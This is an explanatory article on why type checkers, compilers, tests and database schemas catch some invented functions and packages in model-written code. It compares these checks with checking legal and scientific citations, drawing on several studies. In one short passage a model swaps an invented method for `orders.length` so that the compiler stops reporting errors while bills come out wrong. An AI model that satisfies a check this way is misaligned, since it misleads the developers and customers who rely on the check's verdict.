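# Why hallucination stopped being a major problem for some coding tasks: type checkers, compilers and tests as constraints on language models

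## What is a hallucination in code, and what can check a program?

A large language model is a program that continues text, trained on a very large body of writing that includes public source code. People now use these models to write software by describing what they want. The resulting program often works, but sometimes it calls a function that no library contains, passes an argument that the function does not accept, or imports a package that nobody ever published. Researchers call this code hallucination, after the older use of "hallucination" for invented facts in a model's prose. Long before language models existed, programmers had tools that accept or reject code by fixed rules, and these tools catch many of the inventions but miss others.

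### How a model arrives at a function that does not exist

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the request and everything written so far. The software around it picks one token, usually a likely one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer y to a request x is the product of these steps:

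P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, x)

The model computes that product without looking anything up in a library. A high value means that the answer fits the patterns in the training data. Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025) make the same point about perplexity in *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs*. Perplexity, a common measure of a model's certainty, equals exp(−log P(y | x) / n). Low perplexity means high certainty, but code can have low perplexity and still call a function that does not exist.

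Suppose a shop's program has a list called `orders`, in which each order has a total. A model asked to add up the totals might write `orders.sumBy("total")`. The built-in lists in JavaScript and Python have no `sumBy` method, but the guess is reasonable because Lodash, a popular JavaScript library, has a `sumBy` function that does this when called as `_.sumBy(orders, "total")`.

Because a model writes one token at a time, it can't easily recover from this mistake. Once it has produced `orders.sum`, no continuation leads to a real method, because neither language has a list method whose name begins with "sum". Joseph Spracklen, who led a study of invented package names, says in Communications of the ACM's *Nonsense and Malicious Packages* that the valid names form a finite list, and that models can "pin themselves in a corner" where nothing on the list fits. Michael Pradel, a software engineering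 researcher at the University of Stuttgart, adds in the same article that training rarely teaches a model to answer "I don't know". He expects more hallucination on a company's private code, which a public model has never seen.

### Hallucination or ordinary bug?

People also write programs with mistakes in them, so a definition of hallucination has to separate it from ordinary bugs. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, propose a practical test, which is whether a perfect debugger could fix the code without replacing what the code relies on. If it could not, the mistake is a hallucination. The call `orders.sumBy("total")` is one, because it relies on something that doesn't exist and has to be replaced with something that does. A loop over the orders that stops one order early is an ordinary bug, because everything in the loop exists and moving its bound by one repairs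 it.

Dasu and colleagues similarly classify a quicksort (a standard sorting method) with a wrong boundary condition as an error, and code that imports `torchtext.secure_tokenizers`, a module that does not exist, as a hallucination. They also count claims that cannot be true as hallucinations, such as the claim that a program factors numbers quickly by a "Jordan-Perron" method, which does not exist.

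The test leaves some awkward cases. A model may choose a real function that is wrong for the purpose. Dasu and colleagues call this an error if the function could meet the requirement on some reading, and a hallucination if the model attributes behaviour to the function that it doesn't have. Whether a function exists can also depend on the library version. Gao and colleagues list `torch.compile()`, which the machine-learning library PyTorch added in version 2.0, so the function doesn't exist in a project that still uses an older release.

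Misspellings are also hard to classify. Gao and colleagues class `pritn("Hello")` as a mistake and a call to a nonexistent `calculateSquareRoot()` as a hallucination, partly because models tend to produce hallucinations with high confidence. That criterion is difficult to apply, since the code doesn't show how confident the model was. The debugging test leads to the same classifications without using confidence, because `pritn` plainly relies on `print`, which exists. A checker can't distinguish the two errors, because neither name is defined.

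### Why published rates do not compare

Many researchers define hallucination broadly enough to include the loop that stops one order early. *CodeHalu* (Tian, Yan and colleagues, 2024) counts any plausible-looking generated code that cannot execute as expected or fails to meet the requirements. *CodeTD* (Voronkova, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) counts any code that does not solve the problem in the prompt, and the thesis *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) uses much the same definition. *Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) goes furthest, with a classification that includes syntax errors, security holes and dead code.

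Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, define hallucination narrowly. They start from a textbook definition of hallucination as a response unfaithful to the facts of the world, and for code they take the facts to be existing libraries, their interfaces and any context the user supplied. Invented libraries, functions and parameters count as hallucinations, but syntax errors, which they compare to grammatical errors in ordinary language, do not.

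They report several measures for the same answers, so their results show how much the choice of measure matters. One model they tested, the small, open Qwen3 8B, attempted BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks that use 139 libraries.

| What counts as a hallucination | Share of Qwen3 8B's answers |
|---|---|
| Any answer that fails the tests | 59.1% |
| Any answer that fails to execute | 24.0% |
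| Errors that point to a missing module, import or attribute, or to a wrong type | 7.6% |

The top figure is nearly eight times the bottom one, for identical code. Even the bottom figure is approximate, because it is based on four kinds of Python error message, some of which an ordinary bug can trigger. Miranda-Pena and colleagues inspected 600 such failures by hand. In two of their three benchmarks, they traced about a third of the cases to vague task descriptions, such as ones that didn't state what type of data the function would receive.

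The hallucination rate also depends on the choice of tasks. Tian and colleagues report a rate of 33% for GPT-4 on a benchmark they built from tasks where models often failed in the same way. The rate was 0.57% on the part of the benchmark that covers missing or wrongly loaded modules. Dasu and colleagues tested 17 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) on 270 requests that nobody could satisfy, such as a request to use a package that does not exist. The models hallucinated in 54% of their responses to these requests, compared with 5% for 91 matched requests that did have an answer.

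How useful a checker looks also depends on how hallucination is defined. Voronkova and colleagues conclude that static analysis, which examines code without running it, is of little help, because about 78% of the wrong programs in their data had faulty logic. Miranda-Pena and colleagues find that static tools detect between 14% and 85% of library hallucinations, depending on the model and the benchmark. The two results are compatible because static tools are poor at determining whether a program does what the user wanted, but much better at detecting that a function is missing. The literature has not fully separated these categories. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) notes that what looks like a traditional functional bug may stem from an invented entity, and that the studies it covers have barely explored how often this happens.

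From here on, *code hallucination* refers only to generated code that relies on something that does not exist or cannot be true, such as an invented function, argument or package. An *ordinary bug* is a mistake in code whose functions and packages all exist.

### The checks, in order

A checker is any program that accepts or rejects code by fixed rules. The errors a checker can find depend on what it compares the code with.

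| Check | Compares the code with | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | The grammar of the language, such as matching brackets and correct indentation | As soon as a tool reads the file |
| Name resolution | The names that the program declares or imports, and those that the language provides | Before the program runs in most typed languages; in Python, when a line runs |
| Type checker | The type of each value, and the methods and arguments that this type allows | Before the program runs, often while the programmer is still typing |
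| Package installation | The contents of a package registry, a public store of installable code such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript | When someone runs the install command |
| Execution | The values and functions actually present in the running program | Line by line, for the lines that the program reaches |
| Tests | Results that someone has specified for chosen inputs | When someone runs the code on those inputs |
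| Proof checker | A formal statement of what the program must do, usually for every possible input | Before the program runs, once someone has supplied a proof |

In many languages, one program, the compiler, does the first three checks as it translates source code into a form the machine can run.

The order is not strict. A type checker can check a call to a library only if it has a description of that library, so programmers often install packages before they check types. Miranda-Pena and colleagues had to supply their two Python type checkers with generated descriptions of library functions, and call this step critical for finding invented ones. A proof checker can also run before the tests. It comes last because it requires the most work from people. Somebody has to write down precisely what the program should do, and somebody or something has to produce the proof.

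The line `orders.sumBy("total")` passes the first two checks. The parser accepts it because its syntax is valid in both TypeScript (a version of JavaScript with types) and Python. Name resolution finds `orders`, which the program declares, but cannot check `sumBy`, because the names allowed after the dot depend on the kind of value before it. A type checker can catch the error because it identifies `orders` as a list, and lists have no `sumBy` method.

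Without a type checker, the error in this line is caught later, if at all. Package installation won't reveal it, because the line doesn't require a package. The line fails only when the program runs it, so a test exposes the error only if it runs that line.

### Typed and dynamic languages

The language therefore largely determines how early the invented call is detected. Here, a typed language is one whose types a tool checks before the program runs, such as TypeScript, Rust or Java. A dynamic language, such as Python, JavaScript or Ruby, checks types only when it executes a line, unless the programmer adds a separate type checker.

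Suppose the shop normally bills a customer for the latest order, and adds up every order on the list only when the customer closes the account. In TypeScript, a model might write:

```typescript
function amountDue(orders: Order[], accountClosed: boolean): number {
  if (accountClosed) {
    return orders.sumBy("total");
  }
  return orders[orders.length - 1].total;
}
```

The notes after the colons declare types, and `Order[]` means a list of orders. The TypeScript compiler reports that `sumBy` does not exist on that type, without needing any customer, order or closed account.

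The Python version contains the same invented call:

```python
def amount_due(orders, account_closed):
    if account_closed:
        return orders.sumBy("total")
    return orders[-1].total
```

Python loads this file without an error because it looks for `sumBy` only when it executes the third line. Every bill for an open account is correct. When a customer closes an account, perhaps months later, the program stops with an `AttributeError`, which here means that the value has no such method. Lee and colleagues warn of errors like this, which appear only on specific execution paths and can remain unnoticed in a codebase until those paths run.

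Python programmers can choose to check types before running a program. mypy, a type checker for Python, reads type hints, which are optional notes such as `orders: list[Order]`, and finds code that misuses those types. The first example in its documentation is an ordinary bug in which a program asks the user for a number, receives it as text and tries to add 1 to it. A type checker rejects code that contradicts the types, whether a model invented a method or a programmer forgot a conversion.

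It also passes some hallucinations. Of those that Dasu and colleagues collected, 43% used only real packages and functions and would have run. The falsehood was in a comment, a name or the surrounding explanation.

A type error also doesn't necessarily stop a program from running. Python will run a program that mypy, an optional type checker, has rejected. By default, TypeScript's compiler produces runnable JavaScript even after it reports type errors. In either language, the invented call can still reach a customer unless the shop's developers require code to pass the check before it goes live.

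## Why is an invented detail easier to catch in code than in prose?

In *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes a widely read blog about language models, argues that an invented method is the most harmless mistake a model can make. He was responding to developers who try a model for programming and give up on it the first time it invents a method, which he says happens often. He bases his argument on a comparison with prose.

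### Willison's argument

When a program calls an invented method, the computer has no code to execute, so the program fails.

The failure is also hard to overlook, because the program stops and prints an error message. Willison calls running the code "a powerful form of fact checking for free". The developer needs no special knowledge to see that something is wrong, while a reader needs a critical eye, good intuitions and practice in checking facts to catch an invented fact in an essay.

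Finally, the model can use the error message to correct its code. A developer can paste the message into the conversation. Coding agents, which are language models that edit files, run commands and read the results in a loop, read the message and attempt a correction without help. Willison's examples of such agents include Claude Code and ChatGPT's Code Interpreter.

Running code exposes an invented method only if the line that calls it runs, so Willison overstates when he writes that such methods become obvious the moment someone runs the code. In the shop's Python function, the invented call stays hidden until a customer closes an account. Willison knows the problem, and says he has come to regret almost every untested assumption about a rarely used branch. A type checker would catch the call sooner, but it wouldn't catch a false claim in a comment.

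Willison also limits the claim. He thinks the real risk is mistakes that no compiler or interpreter catches immediately, which he says happen all the time. Generated code tends to look good, with sensible names and convincing comments, and he thinks this can give a developer false confidence, just as a fluent answer can mislead a reader. He advises trying out every piece of code by hand, even when it has passed automated tests.

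### The list that a compiler has

The TypeScript compiler can reject `orders.sumBy` because it has a complete list of the methods available on an `Order[]`. The list is complete because a function exists in a program only if the program's own code or a library it uses defines it. If neither does, the function does not exist there, however plausible its name sounds. The list is also specific to the project, including the installed version of each library.

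Nobody has a list of all true statements about the world. Long lists exist of some things, such as court decisions and scientific papers, but they have gaps, so a missing entry proves little. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested AI systems that check legal citations. The tests included 132 correct citations that a lookup in CourtListener, a large free database of US court opinions, did not find. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as invented, while GPT-5, which searched other sources more often, flagged 25%.

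Scientific references are about the easiest details to check in prose, but even their indexes are incomplete. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for 111 million references in two scholarly indexes and then in Google Scholar. Even in papers written before ChatGPT, some references had no match because of formatting errors or gaps in the indexes, so the researchers could not tell whether a model had invented any particular unmatched reference. Instead, they measured how far the unmatched share had risen above its earlier level and used that to estimate that the four collections they studied gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

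Most other claims can't be looked up in an index. *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark that covers law, research, medicine and coding, draws its medical questions only from published guidelines, because otherwise nobody could check the answers against a source. Its coding part counts invented installations, imports and function calls, which a program can look up.

### How much harm gets through

A short formula separates the frequency of invention from the chance of catching it:

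H = r × (1 − d) × c

Here H is the expected harm per task, r is the average number of invented details per task, d is the share of them caught in time, and c is the average harm from one that isn't.

Suppose a model invents 5 details per 100 tasks, whether it writes code or prose. If checkers catch 95% of the invented details in code, 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 remain. If readers catch 30% of those in prose, 5 × 0.70 = 3.5 remain. The prose then does fourteen times as much harm as the code, assuming each missed detail does equal harm. To reduce the prose figure to 0.25 without better checking, the model would have to invent only about 0.36 details per 100 tasks.

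The 30% may be too high. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of invented references got past the moderators of arXiv, a large server for preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. They also traced biology preprints to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained after editing and peer review. So d is roughly 21% for the moderators and 15% for the journals. These are the checks that a paper normally goes through, though neither is a systematic audit of reference lists.

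Language models still invent details in code. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five recent models and found that 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. If inventions do less harm in code, a large part of the reason is that they are more likely to be caught. Some kinds are harder to catch, though, and an invented package name is dangerous if someone has since registered it.

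### Is a visible mistake a warning?

Chris Krycho, in *Yes, Hallucinations are the “Least Dangerous”—Exactly*, accepts all of Willison's argument but draws the opposite lesson. He argues that if a model gets something so basic and easy to check wrong, it will certainly get subtler things wrong too, so a developer who loses confidence in the model after seeing an invented method has understood the tool correctly. Krycho takes no position on whether models are useful, but he says that anyone who uses them well must first have lost confidence in them.

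The formula shows that Willison and Krycho can both be right, because they are discussing different errors. Willison is talking about the harm from the inventions themselves, which is small where d is high. Krycho is talking about r for all the other mistakes, which have a low d, and he treats a visible invention as evidence that this r is large. Both tell developers to expect errors that no tool reports.

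Krycho's inference is reasonable, though "certainly" is too strong. Other mistakes are common, and they made up most of Qwen3 8B's failures in the tests by Miranda-Pena and colleagues, but that doesn't establish that an answer containing an invention is more likely to contain other mistakes too. Zhao and colleagues found closer evidence of such a link in scientific papers. Invented references were 4.5 times as common in manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected as in those they accepted, even though the moderators were mostly looking for other faults.

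Willison has the stronger argument on the practical question, since an invented method is a poor reason to abandon a tool if the mistake is found and fixed on the next run. But neither he nor Krycho mentions that a coding agent often fixes its inventions before the developer sees the code. The subtler mistakes remain, and the developer never gets the warning that Krycho considers so valuable.

### Invented cases in court

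Law has the best public record of what happens when nobody catches an invented detail in prose. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases ChatGPT had made up, as Hicks recounts in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026). Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, began collecting such cases in April 2025. By November 23, 2026, he had found 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Most involve people who represent themselves, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

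The total keeps rising, but new cases have become less frequent. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in a little over half of the fourth. He attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools. He also told Robert that, all things considered, he doesn't think there are that many cases. Clio, a legal software company, used an earlier version of his count in *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* to calculate a rate of about one documented US case in 41,000.

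That rate includes only the inventions that somebody caught. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* counts decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, with a few exceptions. A case enters the database only if the filer missed the invention and a judge or an opponent noticed it. The quarterly number could fall because models invent less, because lawyers check more, or because courts overlook more.

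Measurements of the models only partly support Charlotin's explanation. Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 of the resulting citations. The rate of invented or mismatched citations fell from around 25% for the GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Newer models also put more citations in each document and cited more obscure cases, which take longer to verify. GPT-5.1 dates from late 2025, so the study can't show why the court cases declined during 2026.

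The kind of error may also be changing. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, *A Ceaseless Struggle*, 2026). Searching for the case name won't expose either.

### Error rates with the sources at hand

To prevent hallucination, legal research tools search a collection of legal texts and give the model the passages they find along with the question. This retrieval helps, but far less than a compiler does. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which commercial tools of this type hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. General-purpose models without such tools hallucinated at least 58% of the time in an older study cited in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). Both results predate the current models.

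Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, examined eight retrieval systems built from two search methods and four models. The systems answered 317 questions about EU data protection law and a national civil code. Depending on the system and the body of law, 8% to 48% of answers contained at least one claim the evidence did not support.

On data protection, only 1.5% of the claims made by the best system, which used GPT-5, lacked support. But its answers contained about 18 claims on average, and one answer in five had something wrong with it. A lawyer who checked every claim would find no problem in most answers, and could easily stop checking. A compiler looks up every name in a file each time it runs, which takes almost no time.

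Current models do well on some tests of factual knowledge, but the scores are easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests models on questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and lets them decline to answer. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but this rate counts wrong answers as a share of only the questions a model did not answer correctly. If a model answers 60 questions out of 100 correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 30, its hallucination rate is 10 / 40 = 25%, although only 10% of its responses were wrong. The rate measures how often a model without the right answer gives a wrong one instead of declining, and common training methods reward this kind of guessing.

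Some false statements involve no invention. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that the answers to many of the questions were reliable, but that chatbots sometimes gave outdated rules as current or described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. The equivalent mistake in code is using a function from the wrong version of a library. A checker can compare the function with the version the project has installed, but it has no similar reference for an answer about asylum support.

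### A source that exists may not support the claim

A program can check whether a source exists if it has a good enough list. CourtListener's lookup service compares the citations in a brief with more than 18 million on record and flags those it can't find. Hicks says that checking whether a real case supports the point a lawyer cites it for still takes careful reading. The left half of the table below follows her classification, and the right half gives a rough equivalent in code.

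| Mistake in a legal brief | What catches it | Similar mistake in code | What catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A case that does not exist | A citation lookup | A function that does not exist | A type checker |
| A case that a later court overturned | A citator, which tracks how later courts treated each case | A function that the installed version no longer has | A type checker that reads that version |
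| A real case that does not support the point | A careful read of the case | A real function that does the wrong thing | A test of the result, or a careful read |

The bottom row is as difficult in code as it is in law. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that evaluators should focus on this relation between a claim and its source. The relation depends on factors such as the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the proceedings, none of which a lookup checks.

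AI systems can do some of the careful reading, but they raise false alarms. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and had AI agents look for them. Almost all the agents found more than 80% of the nonexistent cases and mismatched names. An agent that used GPT-5 also found 83% of the misrepresented holdings, while weaker models found about half of the misquotations and misrepresentations. But only 41% of what the GPT-5 agent flagged was a planted error. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 was right about 76% of what it flagged, but it found fewer of the errors, 63% overall.

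Agreement between models can partly make up for an incomplete list. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of 69,557 citations from ten models, accuracy rose from 16.5% to 95.6% when at least three models gave the same citation. Accuracy here again means only that the cited work exists.

A person can also satisfy an existence check without fixing the underlying error. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a Delaware dispute in which the defendants complained of fabricated quotations in the plaintiffs' brief. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted revising the brief with an AI tool and filed a corrected version, which removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

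The same thing can happen in the shop's program. If a model replaces `orders.sumBy("total")` with `orders.length`, the compiler reports no more errors, because `length` exists and is a number, as the function requires. A customer who closes an account now gets a bill for the number of orders instead of their total.

### Queries, spreadsheets and configuration files

Some code is closer to prose, because a mistake in it can produce a wrong answer instead of an error. Database queries are the best-studied example. Most databases accept queries written in a language called SQL, and each database has a schema, which lists its tables and their columns. Suppose the shop keeps its orders in a table with a column called `total`, and the owner wants to know the year's revenue. If a model writes `SUM(order_value)`, the database rejects the query because the column doesn't exist. If it writes `SUM(total)`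 but doesn't exclude cancelled orders, the database returns a number that is too high.

A database schema works much like a compiler's list of names. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026) describes a system that gives the model the current schema and checks queries against it. The paper estimates that this removed 98.7% of the failures caused by invented table and column names. Another 174 queries ran without an error but returned the wrong result. Most of them totalled data at the wrong level, as if someone had asked for sales per customer and received sales per order.

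Error messages help models correct the same class of mistakes, but not others. In *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 could read the database's error messages and try again. Timeouts aside, it corrected every execution error except one undefined column. It did not correct queries that ran but didn't match the request, since these produce no error message. *TAHOE* (2026) describes a typical case, in which a query ends in `LIMIT 1` and so returns a single row when the user wanted everyone who tied for first place.

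A database can accept an invented detail. Schemas list columns but usually not the values in them. A model in *Same Data, Different Schemas* (2026) filtered for "clip" where the data contained "Clip". SQL allows a search for a value that no row contains, so such a query returns nothing, or zero, which a user could easily mistake for the correct answer.

Researchers usually grade a query by comparing its results with those of a reference query, but a wrong query can pass this check. The shop's revenue query, which mistakenly counts cancelled orders, would pass if the test data contained none. *ESQ-Bench* (2026) calls this silent divergence and measures it as a share of the queries that pass. It detects the problem partly by rerunning those queries on data built to expose the difference.

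The reference may also be wrong. In one case from *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026), a database of cars stored fuel economy as text. Text sorts character by character, which puts 9 above 40, so the reference query named a Citroën as the most economical model. The language model converted the text to numbers first, named a Mazda, and failed the test. When two SQL experts reviewed rejected answers from two models, they judged only about 37% of the answers wrong.

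Some spreadsheet errors are also easier to catch than others. Excel displays `#NAME?` when a formula uses an invented function name, but a formula that adds up rows 2 to 19 when the data runs to row 20 gives a plausible total. Whether anyone notices the mistake depends on how well they know Excel. In November 2025 Willison quoted a TikTok video by Ada James about Brenda, an imaginary employee who knows Excel well. Her boss, who doesn't, asks an AI instead of Brenda to change her formula, and can't tell that the AI has broken it.

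Configuration files, which hold a program's settings, can hide an invented detail. Suppose the shop's software reads a setting called `refund_limit`, but a model writes `max_refund: 50` instead. The file is valid, so the parser accepts it. Many programs ignore unrecognised settings, and if this one does, it will use its default limit instead of 50. The developers could have the program check for unrecognised settings and refuse to start if it finds any. Without that check, they may not notice the mistake until the program has issued a refund of 500.

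## Which errors can a type checker find, and which can it not?

How many errors a type checker finds depends on how precisely the types are described, both in the program and in the libraries it uses.

### How the compiler rejects `orders.sumBy`

The TypeScript compiler goes through the line `return orders.sumBy("total")` in steps:

1. It looks for a declaration of `orders` and finds one among the function's parameters.
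2. It reads the type from that declaration, `Order[]`. If a variable has no declared type, the compiler infers one from its value, so after `const first = orders[0]` it treats `first` as an `Order`.
3. It searches the members of `Order[]`. These come from a description of arrays that ships with TypeScript, which lists `map`, `filter`, `reduce` and a few dozen others, but no `sumBy`.
4. If the method existed, the compiler would compare the argument with the method's parameter, and the result with the `number` that the function has to return.
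5. It reports the file, the line and the reason: `Property 'sumBy' does not exist on type 'Order[]'`.

The general rule is short. Suppose a program calls a method m on a value of type T, with arguments a₁ to aₙ, and the surrounding code needs a result of type R. The checker accepts the call if

m ∈ members(T), and type(aᵢ) ≤ param(m, i) for every i, and result(m) ≤ R

where X ≤ Y means that a value of type X can be used wherever the program needs a Y.

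The compiler rejects the invented `sumBy` because arrays have no method with that name. A model might replace it with `orders.map(order => order.total)`. The `map` method exists, but it returns a list of totals and the function has to return a single number, so the compiler rejects this too. The compiler accepts `orders.reduce((sum, order) => sum + order.total, 0)`, which adds the totals, starting from 0, and returns their sum as a number.

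The membership condition is useful by itself. *Hallucination Inspector* (2026) describes a tool for checking code that a model has rewritten to use a different library interface. The tool parses the code, extracts the method calls and constants, and looks each one up in a list built from the official documentation. It works even on fragments that would not compile on their own. The tool uses a list rather than a second language model as judge because, according to the paper, such judges tend to be sycophantic and optimistic.

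### What the checker needs from a library

TypeScript comes with a description of arrays, but other libraries have to supply their own. In Python these descriptions are often stubs, which are files that list a library's functions and classes with their parameters and types, and leave out the code that does the work. If the shop used a library for printing invoices, part of its stub might be:

```python
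class Invoice:
    def add_line(self, description: str, amount: float) -> None: ...
```

A type checker can then reject `invoice.add_row("Delivery", 4.5)`, because there is no `add_row`, and `invoice.add_line("Delivery", "4.50")`, because the amount is text.

Many Python packages don't support type checking yet, according to mypy's *Using installed packages*, and programmers may have to install stubs for them separately. If mypy finds no types for a library, it reports a problem at the import and then gives the whole library the type `Any`, which allows every operation. In the documentation's example, which imports a nonexistent module and calls `does_not_exist.foobar()`, mypy reports an error for the import but not for the call. The call's result is also `Any`, so mypy can't check how later code uses it either.

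Mypy catches an invented package by reporting an error at the import. It gives no warning about an invented function in a real package without types. Programmers can also silence import errors, which are often harmless, but a project that silences all of them will accept invented packages too. Mypy's documentation advises against silencing them all.

Pyright, Microsoft's type checker for Python, can use more type information. According to Pyright's *import resolution*, it looks first for a separate stub package, then for stubs inside the library, and finally for type hints in the library's code. If none of these exist, a setting lets Pyright infer what types it can from the library's source.

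The program's own code needs types as well. By default, mypy skips functions that have no type hints, and mypy's *common issues* warns that it reports no error even for `2 + 'a'` inside one. The shop's Python function has no hints, so mypy would not flag `orders.sumBy("total")`. Pyright does check such functions, but it cannot infer the type of `orders` here, so it would miss the call too. Both would catch it if the programmer or the model wrote `orders: list[Order]`.

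Pyright can sometimes find the error without a type hint. According to Pyright's *mypy comparison*, if a function without hints returns a list of numbers, Pyright infers the return type from the `return` statement, whereas mypy assumes `Any`. Pyright therefore reports an error when code calls `sumBy` on that list, but mypy doesn't.

Typed languages have the same weakness in fewer places. In TypeScript, `JSON.parse`, which turns text from a file or a website into data, returns a value of type `any`. If the shop loads its orders this way and nobody declares their type, the compiler accepts `orders.sumBy("total")`.

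### How much the tools detect in practice

To measure this for Python, Miranda-Pena and colleagues ran mypy, Pyright and a checker of their own on answers from six models: Claude 3, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and three small open models, Gemma 2 2B, Granite 3B and Qwen3 8B. Their checker is a grammar, a formal description of permitted text. A script built it from the documentation inside each library. The checker accepts almost anything until the code mentions a library. After `np.`, for example, the usual abbreviation for the numerical library NumPy, it accepts only names and arguments from NumPy's documentation. For comparison, they asked a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, whether each program would run.

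Besides BigCodeBench, the paper used DS-1000, a set of 1,000 data science problems built on seven libraries, and ODEX, which covers 79 libraries and has questions in four human languages. It reports that 8.1% to 40% of responses used library features that do not exist. That range seems inconsistent with the paper's detailed results, in which 8.1% is the share of GPT-4's errors on DS-1000, rather than of all its responses, that involved such a feature. For the three small models, 5.4% to 22.2% of all answers used a nonexistent feature.

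The next table shows what share of these inventions each tool flagged, from the model where it did worst to the model where it did best.

| Tool | DS-1000 | ODEX | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyright | 39–85% | 26–71% | 14–44% |
| mypy | 26–53% | 12–70% | 3–10% |
| Grammar from documentation | 13–20% | 8–18% | 6–19% |
| o3-mini | 26–78% | 2–34% | 14–50% |

Pyright beat mypy in all but two of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark, which is consistent with its greater use of type inference. Pyright's results ranged from 14% to 85%. Mypy took about one second per program and Pyright about two and a half, compared with four for o3-mini.

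Pyright raised many false alarms as well. Only about a third of the BigCodeBench answers it flagged, which were written by Claude 3, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, contained an error. A developer who sees that many false alarms may start to ignore its warnings.

The detection rates also overstate how well the tools find hallucinations, because a program counts as flagged if the tool reports anything in it, even something unrelated to the hallucination. Miranda-Pena and colleagues went through 600 failures by hand to check whether the tool had identified the actual problem and to judge whether static analysis could ever have caught it.

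| Share of the inspected failures | DS-1000 | ODEX | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by mypy or Pyright | 56.7% | 19.0% | 23.0% |
| Flagged for the right reason | 37.6% | 4.0% | 10.0% |
| Possible to catch with static analysis | 77.0% | 70.5% | 48.5% |

The middle row matters most to anyone fixing the code, because a message about a different line doesn't help with the invented function.

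The gap between the lower two rows comes largely from values that change type as they pass through a program. In pandas, a library for tables of data, the same operation can return one type for a single column and another for several. A checker that loses track of the type can't determine which methods the result has. To catch between 34% and 57% of the failures, the tool would have had to follow values or control flow through the program. Comparing the code with the library's definitions was enough for only 6% to 15%.

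The bottom row is an upper limit for these benchmarks, but it is probably too low for invented names like `sumBy`. The researchers selected failures by the type of Python error message, and about 45% of those they inspected on BigCodeBench occurred while the benchmark's own tests were running. Some of those tests were faulty or accepted only one of several valid solutions. For example, one test checked a plot's title in only one way, though the plotting library offers at least two. A tool that reads only the generated code could not find a mistake in the test.

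The models tested are also old. Claude 3, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 all came out by early 2024, and current models make different mistakes in different proportions. The experiments cover only Python, where types are optional and some libraries declare them more fully than others. Compilers for TypeScript, Rust and Java have more type information, so these percentages are a poor guide to how many errors they would catch.

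### Two invented arguments

Two examples from Miranda-Pena and colleagues show why the tools disagree. The first uses `CountVectorizer`, a class in the machine-learning library scikit-learn that counts the words in a text:

```python
cv = CountVectorizer(stop_words='english', punctuation_pattern=r'\\W')
```

`CountVectorizer` has an argument called `token_pattern`, but none called `punctuation_pattern`. A type checker with a good stub can detect a call that uses the nonexistent argument. It follows the name `CountVectorizer` back to the import, finds the class in scikit-learn's stub, and compares each named argument in the call with the parameters listed there.

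The grammar misses this error because it only examines calls that begin with a library's name or abbreviation. Here the program had imported the class directly, using `from … import CountVectorizer`, so the call doesn't include scikit-learn's name. The researchers could have dropped this requirement, but they expected that to cause more false alarms. The software that applied the grammar also couldn't keep track of imports.

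Neither mypy nor Pyright catches the error in the other example. NumPy's `np.random.choice` picks items at random from a list, and the generated code gave it a list of pairs, `[(3,3),(3,4)]`. The function accepts only a one-dimensional list, so the program fails when it runs. But the stub doesn't specify the type of that argument precisely, so both type checkers accept any list. Some newer tools are being built to close this gap. For example, the type checker Pyrefly has begun to check the shapes of tensors, the multi-dimensional arrays of numbers used in machine learning.

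Poor descriptions also cause false alarms. The grammar rejected `tf.int32`, a valid integer type in the TensorFlow library, because the documentation used to build the grammar didn't list the type.

A type checker's descriptions of a library can also be out of date. One of the paper's examples of an imaginary feature, `tf.Session`, was a standard part of TensorFlow until version 2 removed it. A type checker using stubs left over from version 1 would accept it even if version 2 were installed.

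### Detecting an invention does not remove it

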